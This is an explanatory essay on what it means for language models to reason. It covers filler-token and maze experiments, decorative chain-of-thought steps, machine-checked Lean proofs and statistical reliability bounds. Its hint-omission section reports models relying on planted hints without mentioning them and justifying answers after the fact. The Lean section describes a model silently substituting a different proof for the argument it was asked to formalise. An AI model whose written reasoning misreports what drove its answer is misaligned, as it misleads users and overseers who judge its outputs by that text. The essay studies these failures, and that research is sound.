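DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correct final answers, whether or not the steps before them were sound. DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, that mixed English and Chinese in its working. It then trained the model further on curated English text to make the working readable, which Kambhampati and colleagues say made the answers less accurate. Kempt and Lavie describe other methods, in which people or a second model reward a coherent path to the answer. These methods could make the text more logical, but text that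 reads well can still be a poor record of how the model got its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write accurate accounts.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some string $A$ such that

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid T + A) > P(\text{right answer} \mid T) .$$

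A reasoning model would then have learned to write a useful $A$ for each task, and $A$ would not have to make sense to a person. But the inequality is not evidence against reasoning, because a correct list of intermediate results also raises the chance of a right answer and so fits the description as well as a meaningless string does.

### Three questions in one dispute

Kempt and Lavie disagree with Kambhampati and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both groups accept that writing more text improves a model's answers, and both doubt that the text describes what happens inside the network. The dispute is easier to follow if we ask separately whether the text is needed, whether its meaning matters and whether it is accurate.

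| Question | Definition it serves | Experiment that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text needed? | Behavioural, because the answer says under which conditions the model succeeds | Compare accuracy with the text, with no text and with the same amount of filler, on longer and longer problems |
| Does its meaning matter? | Mechanistic, because the steps can be intermediate results only if the model uses their content | Change a step before the model answers, and see whether the answer changes as the new step implies |
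| Does it report what happened inside? | Use-based, when a user judges an answer by reading the text | Plant something known to affect the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the text mentions it, or compare the text with the network's internal states |

Whether a model needs its written chain of thought, whether it uses it, and whether the text fully and accurately describes how it reached its answer are separate questions. A model might need to write a row of meaningless dots to reach its answer. It might use every line of its working but leave out a hint that influenced it. Or it might accurately describe how it reached an answer that it could have given without writing anything.

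### Dots instead of words

Some models do much worse without writing out intermediate steps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. A network trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind, while one also trained to write out a search before its answer solved 79.9%.

That comparison doesn't show whether the network needed those particular words or just more positions to compute in. To separate the two, Pfau and colleagues replaced the words with dots. They trained a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to decide whether any three number sequences in a list add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. This problem is called 3SUM. With single digits instead of sequences, the list 1, 4, 5 qualifies because the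 sum is 10, which ends in 0. The network had low accuracy when it had to answer immediately, even after five times as much training, but reached 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. On a second task, matching pairs of disguised inputs, it reached 94% with dots.

Dots can help with 3SUM because the work divides into parts that don't depend on each other. The network can add up one pair at each dot's position, and the next layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum. Tracking swaps is different because each row depends on the one before.

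The network also needed special training to use the dots. It learned from a mix of examples, some with dots and some with written steps that split the problem into independent parts. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people write out their working, weren't enough. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two commercial models from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

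Larger and later models do gain from filler without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports results for DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). Each prompt began with five solved examples that also contained filler. On short systems of equations, dots or similar filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model tested with its usual working suppressed, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a spelling task but nothing on addition.

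Brauer and colleagues also converted the activations at each dot into the tokens they most strongly favoured, to see what the models were doing. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first fact was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing. In another test, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The model then gave the first question's answer only 13% of the time, but the copying consistently made that answer more likely.

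Under a behavioural definition, these results can simply mean that the models succeed under more conditions than people thought. Under a mechanistic definition, they are evidence against identifying reasoning with the written text, since the models formed and used intermediate results without writing them down. But the results don't show that dots can replace words in general. The gains are relative to no text at all, on short problems, and in theory dots can't help a model keep track of an unlimited number of swaps.

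### Working that belongs to another maze

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether the meaning of the written working matters. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and took the correct working from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* lists the cells it considers and how far each one is from the start, so a program could check every line. For a second set of training examples, the researchers kept each maze and its correct path but replaced the working with that from a different maze.

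The small networks had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model about 20 times as large, on 50,000 mazes. The table gives the share of new mazes that each model solved. The training mazes have no loops. The "corridor" mazes also have none but tend to have longer passages, and the "cave" mazes have open chambers.

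| Model and training text | Same kind | Corridor | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small, correct working | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, swapped working | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct working | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped working | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small network trained on swapped working did about as well as the one trained on correct working, although none of the searches it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. When the researchers trained on a different kind of maze, the network given swapped working did much better (89.1% against 56.2%), and swapped working also came out ahead in a repeat run with a different random starting point. These networks didn't need working that a reader could follow. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent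 pattern matters more than a correct one, because accuracy fell when they mixed correct and swapped examples and recovered when all the examples were swapped.

They consider the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, largely consistent with this, but its scores on corridor mazes suggest that the content of the working mattered. Swapped working gave it no advantage over learning from paths alone on any of the mazes in the table, while correct working raised its score on corridor mazes by 21 points. Correct working lowered its score on cave mazes, so it doesn't always help. Qwen3-8B may also have seen mazes before, which would explain how it did so well from paths alone.

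Because the swap took place in the training examples, the experiment shows only that a network can learn to benefit from text that is irrelevant to the problem. To find out whether a network trained on correct examples ignores what it writes, researchers have to change the text just before the network answers.

In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths raised one small network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network in the table, however, the working stayed valid. The researchers also gave a network trained on complicated mazes 100 grids with no maze to solve. It found a path in only five and often wrote until it ran out of space, so the amount a model writes is an unreliable measure of how hard a problem is.

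### Steps with little effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did change the text before the model answered. They took a model's own solution to a mathematics problem and slightly altered the numbers in one step. They then cut the text off after that step, added a phrase that prompts for the final result, and measured the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full working. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is

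$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p - p'| + |q - q'|\big) ,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and $q$ and $q'$ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second. The score is then half of 0.30 plus 0.10, or 0.20.

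Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering the step shifts the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The study covered eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. All were open models, so it is unclear whether the leading commercial ones are similar.

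Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. A reader would have taken that check as a reason to trust the result.

The percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the method measures each step's effect immediately after that step. Early in a long solution, the model may have almost no chance of giving its eventual answer, whether or not the step is altered. A step that sets up an equation could then score near zero even though everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal paths. They also found that later steps scored higher on average.

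They also removed steps from finished solutions and asked the model to answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, which supports the claim that much of the text is unnecessary once the rest is there. However, the model may have needed those steps to write the rest.

Removing the highest-scoring steps, by contrast, quickly lowered accuracy. Together with the effects of altering single numbers, this is good evidence that the models use the content of some of the steps they write. On the looser mechanistic definition, which requires a system to form and use intermediate results, those steps, unlike the decorative ones, can count as part of the reasoning.

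### Hints that the text leaves out

The steps in a written chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit something else that affected it. To test this, a researcher can give a model the puzzle about Ann, Bob and Cy twice, the second time with a note that a teacher thinks the answer is Bob. If the model switches from "Ann" to "Bob", the note probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the written working mentions the note or presents "Bob" as the result of comparing heights.

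Chen and colleagues ran such a study in 2025 on reasoning models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often failed to mention hints they had relied on. They mentioned these hints less than 20% of the time in some settings and substantially more often in others. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and Brauer and colleagues give no rates for their successors. Planted hints are also artificial, but Brauer and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found models justifying their answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions, with no hint in the prompt.

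A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in other respects. Brauer and colleagues compared how DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations with dots and with written steps. With written steps, each intermediate value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that the model was working out the values as it went along, rather than finding the answer first and then writing steps to match. The test covered one model and simple problems with a fixed format, so the result may not hold for the long, wandering text of a reasoning model.

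People also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own thinking may reveal little about what produced it. Few would conclude from this that people don't reason, so a model's inaccurate account is weak evidence that the model doesn't reason. But it is a good reason not to treat the account as a record of how the model got its answer.

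A further problem is that users of the main commercial models usually don't see the chain of thought the model wrote. Kambhampati and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold it. Quanta Magazine reports that when OpenAI published the working behind its solution to the unit distance problem, it released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary shows what happened inside the model only if it matches the original chain of thought and the original matches the computation.

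Kambhampati and colleagues also describe their own group's study of users who can't check the answer themselves. Participants who saw a model's working or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. That is a serious problem if the purpose of showing the working is to help people decide when to rely on the model. A mathematician who can check every line of a proof is in a better position, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

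## Whether a decision requires knowing how the system works

A user who can check a model's answer doesn't have to trust its chain of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks people should worry less about how models work. He told Quanta Magazine that he wants models that solve important problems and speed up science, and that it is "more productive to talk about what they can do". Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust these systems, including in fields where answers are hard to verify.

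Mitchell accepts that the process matters more in some cases than in others. Her example is AlphaFold, a Google program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, but it seems to work. Biologists can also compare a predicted shape with one they have measured in a laboratory.

Lawrence and Maasch consider the objection that consistently high scores are enough and that the process behind them is of lesser concern. They answer, "Sometimes yes, sometimes no." In their view, test scores are least reliable when conditions change, when rare events matter or when someone is trying to fool the system, and wrong answers matter most in fields such as medicine and policing. They also argue that any field that requires correct answers requires a valid process, because in logic a sound argument must be valid. But an answer can be correct without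 a sound argument behind it, and someone who has checked it can rely on it. Whether a decision requires knowing the process therefore depends first on whether anyone can check each answer.

### When each answer can be checked

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI concluded that it can, and released a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

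A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof of it. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a reader also has to confirm that no gaps remain and that nobody has added extra axioms. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a model found the proof by reasoning, by assembling pieces of its training text or by trying steps at random.

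Checking its answers can make even an unreliable model useful. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Those 13 solutions would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell them from the other 187. Kambhampati attributes the success of the best systems partly to ordinary software, which often guides the model and verifies its outputs.

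Someone who relies on such a system still relies on the kernel's mechanism, which people designed and can inspect. The steps in the finished proof also meet Lawrence and Maasch's requirement of exactness, whatever happened inside the model. On a relational view, one could therefore say that the model and the kernel together produce valid reasoning, even if the model alone does not.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements, so a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. For example, Erdős Problem 728 asks how large $a+b-n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. If $b = n$, the two expressions are identical and $a+b-n$ equals $a$, which can be arbitrarily large. A Lean proof of this would pass the check without answering the intended question. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem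 #728*, describes an AI system's solution to a version that rules out $b = n$ by requiring $a$ and $b$ to be smaller than $n$ by a fixed proportion. Somebody had to decide that this version was a fair reading of the question.

Models can't yet be trusted to make such decisions alone. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to write part of statistical learning theory in Lean, found three wrong statements that had passed several rounds of review by an AI system. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed bigger and bigger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

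Experts can check a statement without understanding its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

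On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified the proof. Both could be true if the specialists confirmed only that the code passes the check, but neither article makes clear whether that is what happened.

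### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x = 0$ the expression is 1 and this product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it wrote a correct proof using the right factorisation, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. Lean accepted it, and a user who saw only that the check had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

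Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The written proof bounds the derivatives of one function up to a given order using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

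Whether the mismatch matters depends on what someone wants to do. A mathematician who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right and other people can rerun the check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) warns that a check may depend on a particular version of Lean's library. Reusing the bound from the written proof requires checking that argument separately.

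Others want to learn why the theorem is true. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Bubeck's position works well for judging whether the theorem is true, but these readers also want the mathematical reasons. A clear written proof could provide those even if nobody knew how the model had found it.

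Outside mathematics, people can often check some of the steps but not the final judgement. Nwadike and colleagues recommend explicit checks where possible, such as verifying arithmetic, testing whether each step follows the rules of a puzzle, or rerunning the commands an agent says it ran. They argue that the steps matter most when people use them for teaching or debugging, or when an agent acts on them, because a wrong step can then cause problems even if the final answer is right.

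### When nobody can check each answer

Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. If a physician had to reread every message, the model would save no time, so the clinic has to rely on its record. The model sorts 300 test messages and makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the messages are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{300}$. With $p = 1\%$, this is about 4.9%. A model that failed at least 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a clean record, and the clinic can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ cases without a failure, the general bound is

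$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. Rewording the same 300 messages doesn't help, because the new versions are not independent of the old ones.

The bound also holds only if future messages resemble those tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test this condition directly. Even researchers who try hard to meet it can fail. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test by imitating how its creators had collected the original pictures. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, probably because the pictures differed in subtle ways.

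Rare cases are a problem even when the sample is fair. If 1% of the clinic's messages come from patients on an unusual drug, 300 messages will include about three of them. Even if the system answers all three correctly, its failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 63%, at the same confidence level. If a missed warning is most dangerous for those patients, the overall failure figure of 1% will be badly misleading.

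New cases can be worse still. Suppose the clinic starts treating children, who were not included in the test and soon send 10% of the messages. The 1% bound still applies to the adults, but if the model got every child's message wrong, the overall failure rate could be almost 11%. Knowing how the model works would help here. For example, if it judges a patient's heart rate by the normal range for adults, it will often be wrong about small children, whose hearts beat faster.

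### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well models maintain their medical scores when conditions change. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions, and they kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. In spring 2025, six models were instructed to write out a chain of thought and answered both versions of these questions.

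| Model | Right on original questions | Right on changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 38.2 points |

The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models in the study, lost the least.

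Bedi and colleagues argue that the change leaves the clinical reasoning the same, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions. The two versions are probably not equally hard, though. A model can answer an original question by finding the best option, but on a changed one it has to reject every remaining option, and the second-best treatment may look acceptable once the best is gone. Physicians might also do worse on the changed questions, but the study didn't test them. Researchers could ask the 68 questions without options. If a model then gave the right treatment but still didn't choose "None of the other answers" on the changed version, its problem would be with the format rather than the medicine.

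The study therefore gives good evidence that these models' scores depended on seeing the right answer among the options, but weaker evidence that they were matching patterns instead of reasoning. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, the newer models GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 ordinary questions from Japan's national medical exam. As with the altered arithmetic problems, these scores don't show whether newer models have the same weakness, because o3-mini did as well on the original 68 questions.

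### Why the definitions are hard to separate

If a clinic wants to use its model for children but has no record of how the model does with them, it has to assume that whatever produced the right answers for adults will also work for children. This is an assumption about mechanism, even if nobody at the clinic has looked inside the model. The clinic only has to assume that the model doesn't depend on anything true of adults but not of children.

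Researchers could test that assumption by altering the model's internal states, but evidence from interventions is partly behavioural. If they altered a state only while the model was reading adults' messages, they would still have to assume that the state plays the same role when the patient is a child.

Behavioural tests rest on assumptions too. To test whether a model's answers are stable, a researcher has to decide which changes shouldn't affect them. Højer's measure of stability takes a set of harmless changes as given. Bedi and colleagues decided that replacing the right option was harmless, and the models' scores can't show whether that decision was right.

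How much a failure on the changed questions matters depends on what the model is for. If a publisher wants a model to write answer keys for ordinary exam papers, the failure hardly matters, because the right answer will always be among the options. If a clinic wants a model to choose from a list of common diagnoses, the same failure is serious, because "none of these" will sometimes be the correct and most important answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that the scope of an inference determines which alternative conditions are relevant to it.

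The three definitions remain distinct even though the evidence for each seems to depend on another, with use depending on mechanism, mechanism on behaviour, and behavioural tests on use. The clinic can avoid this apparent circularity by testing the model on 300 messages about children instead of guessing from the results for adults. It will still have to assume that next year's children resemble this year's, but that is a much safer assumption.

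### One claim under three definitions

The claim "This model reasons about order" is an invented example. A warehouse manager wants a model to read workers' notes, such as "the blue crate is heavier than the red one", and rank the crates by weight. A machine will then stack them with the heaviest at the bottom, and nobody will check the ranking. The manager can tolerate two bad stacks in 100.

Testers draw 300 past notes at random, each with four comparisons that put five crates in order. The model ranks the crates correctly every time, even when the testers reorder the sentences or write "lighter" instead of "heavier". Researchers then alter an internal state that seems to represent one of the comparisons, and in 45 of 50 notes the ranking changes as they predicted.

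| Definition | Claim | Evidence | Assumption borrowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model ranks crates correctly from such notes, however workers word them | 300 of 300 right, with no change after rewording | From use: the order and wording of the sentences don't matter to someone stacking crates | Supported for five crates |
| Mechanistic | The model combines the comparisons to get its ranking | Altering one comparison had the predicted effect in 45 of 50 notes | From behaviour: the rankings on those 50 notes show what the state does on other notes | Supported on the looser definition, but undecided on Lawrence and Maasch's, which requires exact steps every time |
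| Use-based | The manager is justified in treating the model as a reasoner when stacking crates | A failure rate below about 1%, against a limit of 2% | From mechanism: whatever ranked the past crates will work the same way on future ones | Justified for similar deliveries of five crates |

Under the use-based definition, the model counts as reasoning only if treating it as a reasoner also predicts its rankings better than some simpler description does. Rewording the problem helps test this, because a model that always put the first-named crate at the bottom would have failed when the testers reordered the sentences.

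The behavioural evidence doesn't cover a delivery of 20 crates, but the evidence about mechanism allows a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the model handles each comparison separately and its errors are independent, a 1% failure rate with four comparisons means that it gets each one right about 99.75% of the time. Ordering 20 crates takes at least 19 comparisons, and the chance of getting 19 right is $0.9975^{19}$, or about 0.953. Nearly 5% of the stacks could be bad, which is more than the manager can tolerate. So even if the model does combine comparisons, the manager shouldn't rely on it for 20 crates until somebody has tested it on longer notes.

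### How to word a claim about reasoning

"This model reasons about order" leaves out everything that the manager needs to know. Lawrence and Maasch's checklist for researchers asks them to define reasoning for the particular field, state the system's uses and limitations, and admit when they have no guarantee that the process is valid. It also warns against excessive claims, especially in titles, abstracts and marketing. They recommend that people stop using the word "reasoning" for processes that fall short of their standard. A less drastic option is to keep the word but say which definition it has and how far the evidence goes:

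> In the behavioural sense, version 2 of this model reasons about how five crates rank by weight. It ranked the crates correctly in all 300 delivery notes that testers drew at random from one warehouse's records, and in reordered and reworded copies of each. Nobody has tested it on longer notes or on notes from other warehouses.

The version number matters because a developer may change the model, and the random draw matters because the 3/n bound depends on it. A manager with 20 crates can see from the last sentence that the test doesn't cover them.

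A mechanistic claim should name the supposed process and the intervention that supports it: "The model combines the comparisons in the note, since altering one of them inside the model changed the ranking as predicted in 45 of 50 notes." A use-based claim should name the decision and the acceptable failure rate: "A warehouse that can accept two bad stacks in 100 can let this model rank deliveries of five crates without review."

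Negative claims need the same care. "Language models don't reason about medicine" goes well beyond what Bedi and colleagues found. A more accurate claim is that six models tested in spring 2025 did worse on 68 exam questions when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option, and that nobody gave the changed questions to physicians for comparison.
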